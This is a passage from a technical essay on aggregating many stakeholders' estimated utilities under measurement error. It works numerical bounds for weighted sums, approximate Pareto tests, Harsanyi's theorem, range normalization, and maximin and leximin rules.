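Shukla and colleagues show that if total utility has an upper limit and M is at least n − 1, where n is the number of stakeholders, some option always passes their approximate test. If M is smaller, some menus have no option that passes. With 100 stakeholders, M might have to be 99, a ratio of 99 to 1.

### The gain that a weighted sum can hide

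The simplest way to find an option with bounded trade-offs is to maximize a weighted sum. Geoffrion proves that if every weight is positive, the option with the largest sum has trade-offs bounded by M, where M is n − 1 times the largest ratio between two weights. But working directly with the sum gives a better bound on what estimation errors can hide.

Let the weights a₁, …, a_n be positive and sum to 1, and let x maximize the weighted sum of the estimates. For any other option y, the weighted sum of estimated gains from moving to y is at most zero. Each true gain exceeds its estimate by at most 2δ, and the weights sum to 1, so

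a₁[u₁(y) − u₁(x)] + … + a_n[u_n(y) − u_n(x)] ≤ 2δ.

If y harms nobody, no term on the left is negative, so no single term can exceed 2δ. Hence **a change that harms nobody gives stakeholder j at most 2δ/a_j.**

With ten equal weights and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.2. With 100 equal weights it is 2, which is too large to be informative if utilities lie between 0 and 1. Returning it to 0.2 would require δ = 0.001.

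Changing the weights lowers the bound for some stakeholders and raises it for others. If one of the 100 stakeholders gets half of the total weight and the others share the rest equally, the bound is 0.04 for the favored stakeholder and 3.96 for everyone else. Each stakeholder's bound also depends on the quality of the other stakeholders' data. If stakeholder i's error bound is δ_i, the same argument holds with δ replaced by the weighted average of the δ_i. With 100 equal weights and every δ_i at 0.001, the bound is 0.2. Raising a single stakeholder's δ_i to 0.1 increases the bound to about 0.4 for all 100.

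The bound is tight when utilities have a wide enough range. Suppose 99 stakeholders are indifferent between x and y, but errors make each appear to prefer x by 0.02, so together they seem to lose 1.98 by moving to y. If the last stakeholder would gain 2 from the move and that gain is underestimated by 0.02, it also appears to be 1.98, and the totals tie.

A weighted sum can also miss options with bounded trade-offs. Geoffrion shows that it finds all of them if the options form a convex set and utilities are concave. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) proves a related result for a social utility that nearly satisfies the Pareto conditions. But on a menu of three options worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), no weights make (4, 4) the winner, even though its worst trade-off is only 6 to 4. Someone who wants to keep such compromises available can use the test with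 a fixed M and then choose among the options that pass. With M = n − 1, this test gives each stakeholder the same worst-case protection as an equally weighted sum, 2nδ.

### How much independent errors help

The worst case requires 100 errors that all count against the same option. Independent errors partly cancel in a sum, whereas under the strong test they became more of a problem as the group grew, because one stakeholder who appeared to lose was enough to block an improvement.

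Suppose the errors are independent, average zero and never exceed δ, and that y harms nobody and gives one stakeholder g more than x does. With equal weights, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent errors, says that x looks at least as good as y with probability at most

exp(−g²/(4nδ²)).

With n = 100 and δ = 0.01, the probability is below 1% for a gain of 0.43 and about 0.2% for a gain of 0.5. A system that searches a large menu has more chances of error, so it needs a bound that holds for every pair of options at once. With 99% probability, no hidden gain exceeds 0.58 among ten options or 0.84 among 1,000. These limits are high for utilities between 0 and 1, but they do exclude the largest gains.

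The hidden gain now grows with the square root of the group's size rather than with the size itself. If the group grows from 100 stakeholders to 10,000, keeping the same protection therefore requires estimates that are ten times as accurate rather than a hundred times.

I would not lean on this much when the estimates come from one model trained on everyone's ratings, because shared biases don't cancel.

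If a familiar format makes x look 0.01 better and y look 0.01 worse to all 100 stakeholders, the estimated totals shift by 2 in favor of x. x then ranks above y even if y would actually give someone a full unit more than x and leave nobody worse off.

### A test that can reject everything

The small-loss test seems to avoid the dependence on group size. With η = 2δ, the test ignores any apparent loss that errors alone could produce. A change that truly harms nobody has estimated losses of at most 2δ, so if an option passes under the estimates, no harmless change from it can bring a true gain of more than ε + 2δ. With ε = 2δ and δ = 0.01, that limit is 0.04 for any number of stakeholders.

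The catch is that there may be no option that passes. Suppose three stakeholders have these estimated utilities for three options:

x = (0, 0, 0), y = (4δ, −2δ, −2δ), z = (2δ, 2δ, −4δ).

| Move | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 | Stakeholder 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x to y | +4δ | −2δ | −2δ |
| y to z | −2δ | +4δ | −2δ |
| z to x | −2δ | −2δ | +4δ |

In each move, someone gains more than 2δ and nobody loses more than 2δ, so y eliminates x, z eliminates y, and x eliminates z. The same menu shows why M must be at least n − 1. Every move has a gain-to-loss ratio of 2, so any M below 2 rules out all three options.

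Two stakeholders can't produce such a cycle. If one gains more than 2δ and the other loses at most 2δ, their total utility rises. Each elimination therefore replaces an option with one that has a higher total, so a series of eliminations can't return to where it started. On a finite menu, the option with the highest total passes. With three stakeholders, this argument fails because two losses of 2δ can cancel a gain of 4δ.

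Gutiérrez and colleagues avoid cycles by imposing two requirements. The changes that count as improvements must form a convex set, so that a mixture of improvements is also an improvement, and a change and its reverse cannot both count. The small-loss test violates convexity because it counts each of the three moves in the table as an improvement, while an equal mixture of them is no change at all.

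One way to restore convexity is to tolerate losses in proportion to the total gain. *Limit Behaviour of Approximate Proper Solutions in Vector Optimization* (Gutiérrez, Huerga et al., 2019) describes a construction by Kaliszewski that amounts to counting a change as an improvement if nobody loses more than a fixed fraction κ of the net total gain. Every improvement then raises the total, so cycles are impossible. But a change that harms nobody can now go undetected with a total gain as large as 2δ(n + 1/κ), which again grows with the number of stakeholders n. With ten stakeholders, δ = 0.01 and κ = 0.1, this is 0.4.

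Raising ε in the small-loss test has the same effect. An elimination is certain to raise the total only if ε is at least (n − 1)η, which is 2(n − 1)δ here. Adding the 2δ for errors in the gain brings the guarantee to 2nδ, the same as for an equally weighted sum.

### Choosing which guarantee to give up

No rule can keep the missed gain below 2nδ on every menu. If the system has the three estimates above and picks x, the true utilities could be (−δ, −δ, −δ) for x and (5δ, −δ, −δ) for y, since each differs from its estimate by only δ. Then y gives the first stakeholder 6δ more and harms nobody. If the system picks y or z instead, the errors can hide the same gain in the next option around the cycle. With n stakeholders, a cycle of n options can hide a gain of 2nδ in this way, whichever option the system picks. With 100 stakeholders, δ = 0.01 and utilities between 0 and 1, a cycle among just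 50 of them can hide a gain of 1, the largest possible.

So no test can guarantee that some option passes, withstand any errors up to δ, and protect each individual equally well in groups of every size. The ε-weak test doesn't protect individuals, and the no-loss test isn't robust. The small-loss test, with ε and η both at 2δ, is robust and protects individuals, but sometimes no option passes it. Weighted sums and the test with M = n − 1 are robust and always leave at least one option, but they protect each person less as the group grows.

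The conflict is mild when there are only a few stakeholders. With five equal weights and δ = 0.01, a weighted sum can miss a gain of at most 0.1 for any stakeholder. Treating a large population as a few blocs helps less than it seems to, because the bound then applies to each group's average. If 100 people form five groups of 20, and the system adds up the groups' average utilities, a change that harms no one can raise a group's average by at most 0.1. But an average gain of 0.1 across 20 people could be a gain of 2 for one of them, which is the same bound as without groups.

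The small-loss test becomes more attractive if the system is allowed to postpone its decision. When the test rejects every option, the cycle shows which comparisons are too close for the current estimates to settle, and so which ones are worth asking people about again. Halving δ would halve the loss that counts as negligible. If the new estimates still showed the same gaps, each move in the cycle would impose a loss above that threshold on someone, and all three options would pass.

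## Weighted sums of utilities and Harsanyi's theorem

A weighted sum always leaves the system at least one option to choose and withstands any errors up to δ. In an older argument that does not involve errors, Harsanyi (1955) showed in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that a planner who respects unanimous preferences and handles risk consistently must rank options by a weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities. Similarly, a planner who nearly respects unanimity nearly uses a weighted sum. But the theorem does not determine the weights, and estimates of them can be far off.

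### What the theorem says

The options now include lotteries. Each stakeholder values a lottery at its *expected utility*, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The planner does the same with a utility function u₀ of its own. Suppose that whenever every stakeholder finds x at least as good as y, the planner does too. Then there are weights a₁, …, a_n, none of them negative, and a constant b such that, for every option x,

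u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + a_n u_n(x) + b.

Harsanyi's own premise was weaker, requiring only that the planner be indifferent between two options whenever all the stakeholders are. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) point out in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that this allows negative weights, so making someone better off could count against an option. The weights are all positive if the planner must also strictly prefer one option to another whenever nobody finds it worse and someone strictly prefers it.

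Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with an example in which a planner divides fruit between two people. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both value a coconut at 0. In one lottery, a coin flip decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like and which gets a coconut. Both lotteries give each person a 50% chance of a coconut, so Ann and Bob are indifferent between them, and the planner must be too. If the planner's utility for two coconuts is 0, then giving both people their fruit must be worth as much as giving Ann alone her apple plus giving Bob alone his strawberry. When Bob gets a coconut regardless, the planner has to rank lotteries as Ann does, so Ann's part of the sum is a fixed multiple of her utility, and the same holds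 for Bob.

Harsanyi's theorem depends on the lotteries. On the earlier menu of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), a planner can rank (4, 4) first without overriding a unanimous preference, but no weighted sum ranks it first. Once the menu includes lotteries, both stakeholders prefer a coin flip between the other two options, worth (5, 5), to (4, 4). A planner who ranks (4, 4) above each of those options must also rank it above the coin flip, which contradicts both stakeholders' preferences.

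### Respecting unanimity to within ε

Nascimento studies a planner who respects unanimity only approximately. The planner satisfies *ε-Semistrong Pareto* if, for all options x and y,

u₀(x) ≥ u₀(y) − ε whenever u_i(x) ≥ u_i(y) for every stakeholder i.

In other words, if everyone finds another option at least as good as y, the planner may still prefer y, but by no more than ε. Nascimento proves that this condition holds if and only if some weighted sum of individual utilities, with nonnegative weights and an added constant, is within ε/2 of u₀ at every option. Setting ε to zero gives Harsanyi's theorem.

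One direction is easy to prove. If everyone finds x at least as good as y, any such weighted sum ranks x at least as high. The planner's utility can be at most ε/2 below the sum at x and ε/2 above it at y, so the planner prefers y by at most ε.

The other direction requires finding suitable weights. The proof amounts to analyzing a game in which one player picks the weights and wants a low score, while the other picks x and y and wants a high one. The score is

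u₀(y) − u₀(x) + a₁[u₁(x) − u₁(y)] + … + a_n[u_n(x) − u_n(y)].

Suppose the weights are chosen first. Subtracting the weighted sum from u₀ leaves a remainder, and the score is the remainder at y minus the remainder at x. The second player therefore picks the y with the highest remainder and the x with the lowest, which makes the score the gap between the two, called the spread.

Now suppose the player who picks the options moves first. If any stakeholder prefers y to x, the other player can push the score down without limit by raising that stakeholder's weight. So the first player must pick a pair for which every stakeholder finds x at least as good as y. The other player's best reply is then to set every weight to zero, which leaves a score of u₀(y) − u₀(x), the size of the planner's violation of unanimity.

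The minimax theorem says that the order of moves doesn't affect the score in a game like this, where the score is linear in each player's choice and the set of options is closed and bounded. The smallest possible spread therefore equals the largest violation. Centering the remainder on zero halves the distance, which gives Nascimento's duality formula:

min over w of max over x of |u₀(x) − w(x)| = ½ max{u₀(y) − u₀(x) : u_i(x) ≥ u_i(y) for every i},

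where w ranges over weighted sums with nonnegative weights, plus a constant. The formula covers lotteries over any finite set of outcomes. Nascimento extends the equivalence, though not the formula, to option sets that aren't closed and bounded.

An example with three outcomes shows how it works. The last column gives the closest weighted sum, 0.9u₂ + 0.05.

| Outcome | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 | Planner | Closest weighted sum |
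| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

Both stakeholders are indifferent between Q and R, but the planner prefers R by 0.1. This is the largest violation because the stakeholders have opposite preferences and can agree only about lotteries that give P the same probability. The formula gives a distance of 0.05 between the planner's utility function and the nearest weighted sum, which matches the table. If the planner's utility for Q were 0 instead of 0.9, the largest violation would be 1, the full range of u₀, so no weighted sum would fit better than the constant 0.5.

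The weights in this example aren't unique. Weights of 5 and 5.9 fit as well as 0 and 0.9, because the stakeholders' utilities always add up to 1, so adding 5 to both weights only changes the constant. A planner's utility can therefore be close to a weighted sum even when there is no definite answer to how much each stakeholder counts. D'Aspremont and Mongin note that Harsanyi's weights are unique if, for each stakeholder, there is a pair of lotteries between which that stakeholder has a preference and all the others are indifferent.

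*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes, in the context of machine learning, that Harsanyi's theorem also assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities. When people differ in both beliefs and tastes, exact unanimity can force the planner to adopt one person's beliefs and one person's tastes. Nascimento finds that allowing a small tolerance removes part of this problem. If everyone's utilities for final outcomes are within ε/2 of one person's, the planner can combine that person's tastes with an average of everyone's beliefs and still be within ε/2 of a weighted sum.

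### Positive weights and how little they guarantee

ε-Semistrong Pareto allows a weight of zero, which ignores a stakeholder completely. An obvious remedy is *ε-Strong Pareto*, which adds that u₀(x) must be strictly greater than u₀(y) − ε if someone strictly prefers x and nobody prefers y. Nascimento shows that this isn't always enough to make the weights positive.

In his counterexample, the options are the points (s, t) of a quarter disc, with s and t at least 0 and s² + t² at most 1. The only stakeholder has utility t, the planner has utility −s, and ε is 1. The planner's preference between two points can reach 1 only if the worse point is (1, 0), which the stakeholder never strictly prefers to anything because t is 0 there. So ε-Strong Pareto holds. But if the stakeholder has a positive weight a, the remainder is −s − at, and its spread over the quarter disc is √(1 + a²), which is more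 than 1, so the stakeholder's weight must be zero to keep the spread within ε.

The curved edge causes the trouble. Moving along it from (1, 0) until the stakeholder gains 0.1 lowers s by only 0.005, and a gain of 0.01 lowers s by only 0.00005. The planner's violation, measured against the point (0, 0), therefore drops below the limit of 1 by an amount that becomes negligible relative to the stakeholder's gain as that gain shrinks.

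Nascimento's sequential version of the condition rules this out. It forbids any sequence of pairs of options in which some stakeholder gains and two quantities become negligible relative to that gain: everyone else's losses, and the amount by which the planner's violation falls short of ε. This version resembles Geoffrion's limit on trade-offs and holds if and only if u₀ is within ε/2 of a sum with strictly positive weights. For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, ε-Strong Pareto alone is enough, because the set of lotteries has flat sides.

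A positive weight may still give a stakeholder very little protection. In another of Nascimento's examples, the planner adopts stakeholder 1's utility function but still satisfies ε-Strong Pareto for every positive ε, because a weighted sum with a tiny weight on stakeholder 2 is close enough to that function. With a weight of 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the earlier bound of 2δ/a_j on the gain that can go undetected because of errors is 20.

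### Estimation error as a violation of unanimity

Suppose the system ranks options by a weighted sum of estimates, u₀ = a₁û₁ + … + a_nû_n, with nonnegative weights that add up to A. If every stakeholder truly finds x at least as good as y, then for each i

û_i(x) ≥ u_i(x) − δ ≥ u_i(y) − δ ≥ û_i(y) − 2δ.

Multiplying each inequality by a_i and adding them up gives u₀(x) ≥ u₀(y) − 2δA. Therefore **a weighted sum of estimates satisfies ε-Semistrong Pareto for the true utilities, with ε = 2δA**. The bound δ also holds for lotteries, because the error in a lottery's expected utility is an average of the errors in the utilities of its outcomes.

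If the weights sum to 1 and δ = 0.01, then ε = 0.02. When welfare is the weighted sum, the general bound on welfare loss is also 2δA.

Such a system is within δA of a weighted sum of true utilities even without the theorem, because applying the same weights to the true utilities gives a sum that close. The theorem is more useful for a system of unknown design. If that system maximizes an expected utility and never overrides a unanimous preference by more than 0.02, it must be within 0.01 of some weighted sum, though the weights might be very unequal. An auditor could establish this by looking for overrides larger than 0.02.

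Nascimento also considers a planner who follows unanimous preferences only when they are strong enough. A weighted sum of estimated utilities also does this. If everyone truly prefers x to y by at least 2δ, then each person's estimated utility is at least as high for x as for y, so the system ranks x at least as high as y.

### Dividing by an estimated range

So far the weights have been fixed and free of error. But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine them, since doubling Ana's utilities and halving her weight leaves the sum unchanged. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, argue that even equal weights are meaningful only if the scale of each person's utility is, and choice data don't reveal that scale.

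A common answer is to set each stakeholder's worst option to 0 and best option to 1 before adding up, which is called *relative utilitarianism*. This gives stakeholder i a weight of 1/R_i, where R_i is the difference between the utilities of their best and worst options. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that nobody can then outweigh the others by reporting enormous utilities. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive two versions from general axioms, one using the range over the current menu and the other using the range over every alternative that could arise.

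The system has to estimate the range, and errors at both ends can change it by 2δ. The table shows the effect when δ = 0.02.

| True range | Estimated range | True weight | Estimated weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.96 to 1.04 | 1 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 5 | 4.2 to 6.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.09 | 20 | 11 to 100 |
| 0.04 | 0 to 0.08 | 25 | 12.5 to no limit |

The stakeholders with the least at stake thus have the least reliable weights. For example, the stakeholder with a range of 0.05 has a true utility of 0 for the worst option and 0.05 for the best. Options x and y are worth 0.03 and 0.01 to this stakeholder, so x is ahead by 0.4 after scaling. If another stakeholder prefers y by 0.6 after scaling, with no error, y should win. But if the first stakeholder's estimates, each off by at most 0.02, put the worst option and y at 0.02 and the best option and x at 0.03,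 x appears to be ahead by 1 and wins.

The rule is discontinuous at exact indifference. Peitler and Schlag set all the utilities of a completely indifferent stakeholder to 0, so that person has no influence, but a stakeholder whose utilities have a range of 0.0001 has as much influence as anyone else. Noisy estimates almost never show exact indifference. On a menu of 100 options with independent, normally distributed errors, the estimated range of a truly indifferent stakeholder is about five times the standard deviation of the errors. Scaling then stretches this noise to fill the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the stakeholder gets full influence, and random errors determine which options that influence favors.

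There is a limit to the damage when ranges are large. An option's estimated position between worst and best describes a mixture of the two estimated endpoints. The same mixture of the true endpoints differs by at most δ, and the option's own estimate is off by at most another δ. So the error in its scaled utility is at most 2δ/R_i. By the same reasoning as for the general welfare bound, the system loses at most

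4δ(1/R₁ + … + 1/R_n)

in total scaled utility. With ten stakeholders, δ = 0.01 and every range equal to 1, that is 0.4 out of a possible 10. If every range is 0.1, it is 4.

Some decisions also leave a lot of room for error in the weights. Peitler and Schlag describe a monopolist who can charge students $20 and adults $35, or everyone $30. Under the single price, students lose $7,500 in total and adults gain $18,750, so adding up dollars favors the single price. Separate prices are better if a dollar to students counts for more than 2.5 times a dollar to adults. With groups of equal size, range scaling makes this ratio about 6.1, so separate prices would still be better if the estimated ratio were too high by a factor of 2.4.

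### Other ways to set the weights

Using a wider set of alternatives makes the ranges larger and the weights more stable, and it can also be fairer. In an example by Pearce that Peitler and Schlag discuss, option x gives four children 1,001 toys each and lets a fifth die, while option y gives the four 1,000 toys each and saves the fifth. If only x and y count, scaling reduces the choice to a majority vote, and x wins four to one. If the set also includes alternatives in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy becomes a tiny fraction of each of those four children's ranges, and y wins.

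But the result then depends on options that nobody would choose. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow made this complaint in 1951. Suppose Ana values x at 1 and y at 0, and Ben values them at 0 and 1. The scaled totals for x and y are tied. Now add an option z that Ana values at −1 and Ben at −0.1. Both rank z last, but Ana's range doubles while Ben's grows by only a tenth. The scaled total becomes 1.09 for x and 1.5 for y, so y wins.

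Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, describe choosing weights as choosing a common unit. For example, we can pick a change that everyone welcomes and count each person's gain from it as one unit. Each person's weight is then 1 divided by their unscaled gain. If everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes, using the move from worst to best as the unit gives range scaling. Any such unit has the same error of up to 2δ in the denominator, so it is safest to choose a change that everyone values highly. Whether everyone really benefits equally from that change remains an ethical judgment.

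*Quantifying Inefficiency* mentions another unit, due to Fleurbaey and Zuber, that equalizes the value of a little extra income at the poverty line. That value is hard to estimate because it is a small difference between two utilities. If the true gain from a small increase in income is 0.1 and δ = 0.02, the estimate can be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.14, and the weight can be 29% too low or 67% too high.

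*Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) derives each person's weight from their *just noticeable difference*, the smallest improvement they detect reliably, usually defined as 75% of the time. If society follows a person's noticeable preferences whenever nobody else is affected, each person's weight must be 1 divided by their just noticeable difference. In the Bradley–Terry model, this difference is about 1.1/β_i, where β_i measures how consistently person i chooses. The weight is therefore proportional to β_i, so the weighted sum adds up the products β_i u_i, which are exactly what choices reveal.

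This solves the identification problem, and nearly indifferent people no longer get huge weights. But someone who answers carelessly then counts for less. It also doesn't help when someone almost always makes the same choice, because small errors in the observed frequency still cause large errors in estimated utility.

A simpler repair is to divide by the larger of the estimated range and 10δ. With δ = 0.02, the system then never divides by less than 0.2, so the stakeholder with a true range of 0.05 gets a weight of 5 whatever the errors. The drawback is that this person's whole range now counts for only 0.25 instead of 1. I think this trade-off is usually worthwhile, although the repair also reduces the influence of people whose preferences are hard to measure.

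Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey avoid utility scales by averaging choices. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 90% of the first and 30% of the second prefer a to b. Their rule picks a with probability 60%. Maximizing the sum of utilities would pick a if everyone cares equally, but b if the second group cares three times as much, and choice data can't distinguish these cases. With the averaging rule, an error of 2 percentage points in both groups' shares changes the probability of picking a by at most 2 points. They also report that, if every group has a positive weight, the rule always achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible total utility, whereas maximizing a sum with the wrong intensities can do arbitrarily badly. However, the rule requires choosing at random, and in this example it would pick b 40% of the time.

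### What a sum leaves out

Even with perfect weights, a sum does not depend on how utility is distributed. It ranks (10, 0) above (4.9, 4.9). One reply is that utility already reflects diminishing returns, so moving resources from someone with a lot to someone with little often raises the total. But this favors equal resources, not equal utilities. The numbers also may not measure well-being at all, since Harsanyi's theorem derives them from preferences over lotteries. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that the philosopher John Broome calls this the standard objection to Harsanyi's argument.

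Others reject the theorem's premises. Suppose two people would benefit equally from an item that only one of them can have. A sum treats giving it to the first person, giving it to the second and flipping a coin as equally good. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that flipping a coin is better because it gives both a fair chance, but a planner who maximizes expected utility can't have that preference. Estimation error adds to the unfairness, because if the estimated benefits are 1.01 and 1, the system will give the item to the first person every time the same choice comes up.

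A planner who cares about equal outcomes also has to override some unanimous preferences. Suppose the possible outcomes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), and the planner adds up the square roots of the utilities to favor equality. The equal outcome scores 1.34 and the others score 1. But both stakeholders prefer a coin flip between the unequal outcomes, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. By Nascimento's measure, the violation is 0.34, the full range of the planner's utility, so no weighted sum approximates the planner's utility better than a constant does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some authors accept such violations because they think unanimous preferences should bind the planner only when they concern final outcomes, not gambles that will leave someone with nothing.

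## Putting the worst off first: maximin and leximin

A planner who wants more equality than a sum provides can judge each option by its worst-off stakeholder. *Maximin* picks the option whose worst-off stakeholder does best, so it ranks (4.9, 4.9) above (10, 0). *Leximin* starts the same way but breaks ties by the second-worst-off stakeholder, then the third, and so on. Both rules are usual ways of turning the philosopher John Rawls's priority for the least advantaged into a formula. Both compare utility levels across people, which choice data alone can't support. (Applied to gains over what each stakeholder would get without an agreement, maximin becomes the egalitarian bargaining solution.)

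### What maximin guarantees

The minimum has L = 1 in the general bound on welfare loss, so **maximin applied to the estimates leaves the worst-off stakeholder at most 2δ below the highest minimum available.** For δ = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.02, regardless of the number of stakeholders.

In this bound, δ is the error for the worst-measured stakeholder. If the system knows 99 people's utilities to within 0.001 and one person's only to within 0.1, the bound is 0.2, because the badly measured person may be the worst off. Maximizing the average would lose at most 0.004, because one person's error has little effect on the average.

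Random errors also distort the minimum. The lowest of many noisy estimates is usually one with a large negative error, so an option looks worse the more people are near the bottom. Suppose option P gives 100 people 0.50 each, while Q gives one person 0.49 and the other 99 people 0.60. Maximin should pick P. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, it picks Q about 92% of the time. By maximin's own standard this mistake is small, because it lowers the true minimum by only 0.01.

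A bigger problem is that maximin can waste utility. Its choice is always weakly Pareto optimal, because an option that is better for everyone has a higher minimum, but it may not be strongly Pareto optimal. Suppose one stakeholder gets 0.3 whatever the system does, and the options are worth (0.3, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.9, 0.9). They tie under maximin, so an error of 0.01 in the estimate of the first stakeholder's utility is enough to make the system choose the wasteful one.

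### A tie-breaker that needs exact ties

With exact utilities, leximin picks (0.3, 0.9, 0.9), because the second-lowest utility is 0.9 instead of 0.4. Leximin always satisfies strong Pareto. If y dominates x and we sort each from lowest to highest, every utility in y is at least as high as the one in the same position in x, and at least one is strictly higher. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) uses leximin to choose among prediction models whose worst-off groups fare equally well.

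But if the first stakeholder's estimate is 0.31 under the wasteful option and 0.30 under the other, there is no tie to break, and leximin makes the same mistake as maximin. With a finite set of options, estimates with continuous random errors almost never tie, so leximin and maximin almost always choose the same option. Leximin's extra guarantee holds only for the estimated utilities.

The general bound on welfare loss doesn't help either. Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023) note in *Leximin Approximation* that no welfare function can represent the leximin ranking in every problem. Leximin is also discontinuous. It ranks (1/k, 1/k) above (0, 1) for every k, but it ranks the limit, (0, 0), below (0, 1).

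### Why no ranking can have all three properties

Any ranking that shares leximin's kind of priority for the worse off must give up either continuity, as leximin does, or strong Pareto. *A characterization of maximin* (Bosmans and Ooghe, 2013) states this priority as *Hammond equity*, which applies when a change raises the utility of the worse off of two people and lowers that of the better off, without reversing their order or changing anyone else's utility. The result must then be at least as good as before, no matter how little the worse off person gains or how much the better off person loses.

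Now suppose a ranking satisfies Hammond equity, continuity and strong Pareto.

1. For every k ≥ 3, moving from (0, 1) to (1/k, 2/k) raises the worse-off person and lowers the better-off one, who stays ahead. By Hammond equity, (1/k, 2/k) is at least as good as (0, 1).
2. As k grows, (1/k, 2/k) converges to (0, 0). By continuity, (0, 0) is at least as good as (0, 1).
3. But (0, 1) gives the second person more and the first no less. By strong Pareto, (0, 1) is strictly better than (0, 0), which is a contradiction.

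With more than two people, the same proof works if we hold everyone else's utility fixed. The proof doesn't require the ranking to be complete or transitive, or to treat people alike.

In a transitive ranking, weak Pareto and Hammond equity together place the option with the higher minimum first. For example, they rank (2, 2) above (1, 100). Everyone prefers (1.2, 101) to (1, 100), Hammond equity ranks (1.4, 1.6) at least as high as (1.2, 101), and everyone prefers (2, 2) to (1.4, 1.6). So (2, 2) ranks higher even though the second person loses 98 and the first gains only 1. The other axioms matter only when the minimums are equal. Bosmans and Ooghe prove that if the ranking also treats people alike and is continuous, it must be maximin. They credit Hammond (1976) with showing that replacing continuity and weak Pareto with strong Pareto gives leximin. Miyagishima (2010), in *A characterization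 of the maximin social ordering*, derived maximin without requiring equal treatment, but Bosmans and Ooghe show by counterexample that this works only if the ranking can compare every pair of options.

Weakening Hammond equity does not remove the conflict. The criterion may be too strong, since it supports moving from (10, 100, 1000, 1000) to (11, 11, 1000, 1000), which increases inequality by the Gini index and several other standard measures. Bosmans and Ooghe therefore propose a weaker version, which applies only when one person is worst off and all the others are equally well off. With three people, this version still ranks (1/k, 2/k, 2/k) at least as high as (0, 1, 1), and the same steps lead to a contradiction. To avoid it, a ranking has to limit how much the better off can lose for a tiny gain to the worst off, much as bounded trade-off efficiency limits the gain that a tiny loss can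 block.

### How an error of 0.01 moves a third group by 0.25

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, study leximin for prediction models that serve several demographic groups. Each group's utility is lower the more often the model errs on its members, so leximin minimizes the highest group error, then the second-highest, and so on. The system may also pick at random between models. In their example, with α = 0.01, it has two to choose from:

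| Model | Error on group 1 | Error on group 2 | Error on group 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| K | 0.52 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Equal mixture | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The lowest possible worst-group error is 0.50, and only H achieves it, since any chance of using K raises group 1's error. Exact leximin therefore picks H, and the third-highest error is 0. If the system misjudges the lowest worst-group error as 0.51, it can use K with a probability of up to one half. An equal mixture of H and K then minimizes the second-highest error, at 0.25, but raises the third-highest error to 0.25.

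The estimates can cause this directly. If they put group 1's error at 0.51 under both models, each estimate is off by only 0.01, and leximin picks the equal mixture. It is hard to call the mixture a worse compromise, since total error rises by just 0.01. The problem is that such a small misestimate for group 1 has so large an effect on group 3's outcome.

A small error can have a larger effect when the gap between H and K is smaller. If the system accepts a worst-group error of 0.50 + t, with t at most 0.01, it can use K with probability t/0.02, which gives group 3 an error of 25t. With a gap of 0.0002 instead of 0.02, the multiplier would be 2,500, so no constant multiplier holds for every problem. Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, prove that for any fixed set of lotteries over finitely many options, the result approaches the exact leximin solution as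 the tolerance shrinks to zero. They also give a curved set whose leximin solution is (0, 0, 1). An approximate search of that set with tolerance t can return (−t², t/2, 3/4), so the highest utility stays at 3/4 however small t is.

Their result for lotteries covers an inexact search when the system knows the utilities. Errors in the utilities themselves can still make leximin's choice jump. If group 1's true error is 0.50 under both H and K, leximin picks the equal mixture, but an estimate of 0.5001 for K makes it pick H, which doubles group 2's error.

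### A definition that generalizes from a sample

Requiring every sorted error to be within α of its exact leximin value would exclude the equal mixture, because 0.25 is far from 0. Diana and colleagues therefore define approximate leximin by building the slack into the search. Each step keeps the models whose error at the current rank is close enough to the best among the remaining models. The slack can be anything up to α and can differ from model to model. A model is approximately fair if it passes every step under some choice of slacks, with a further margin of α at each step.

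Their algorithms use the sum of the j highest errors instead of the error at rank j. Mixing two models can raise the second-highest error above its level in either one. For example, an equal mix of models with group errors (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) has errors (0.25, 0.25), so the second-highest error rises from 0 to 0.25. The mixture's sum of the j highest errors never exceeds the average of the two models' sums, which makes the search tractable. The two definitions agree when α = 0, but their exact relation for larger α is unknown.

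The version with sums also carries over from a sample to the population. Suppose that for every model and group, the error in the sample is within β of the true error. If a model meets the definition with tolerance α in the sample, for the ℓ highest errors, it meets it in the population with tolerance

α + 2ℓβ.

A sum of up to ℓ errors can be off by ℓβ for the chosen model and by another ℓβ for its best competitor, so the tolerance grows by 2ℓβ, or 0.06 with three groups and β = 0.01. The data needed from the smallest group grows roughly with ℓ²/α², so ranking ten groups instead of three takes about 11 times as much.

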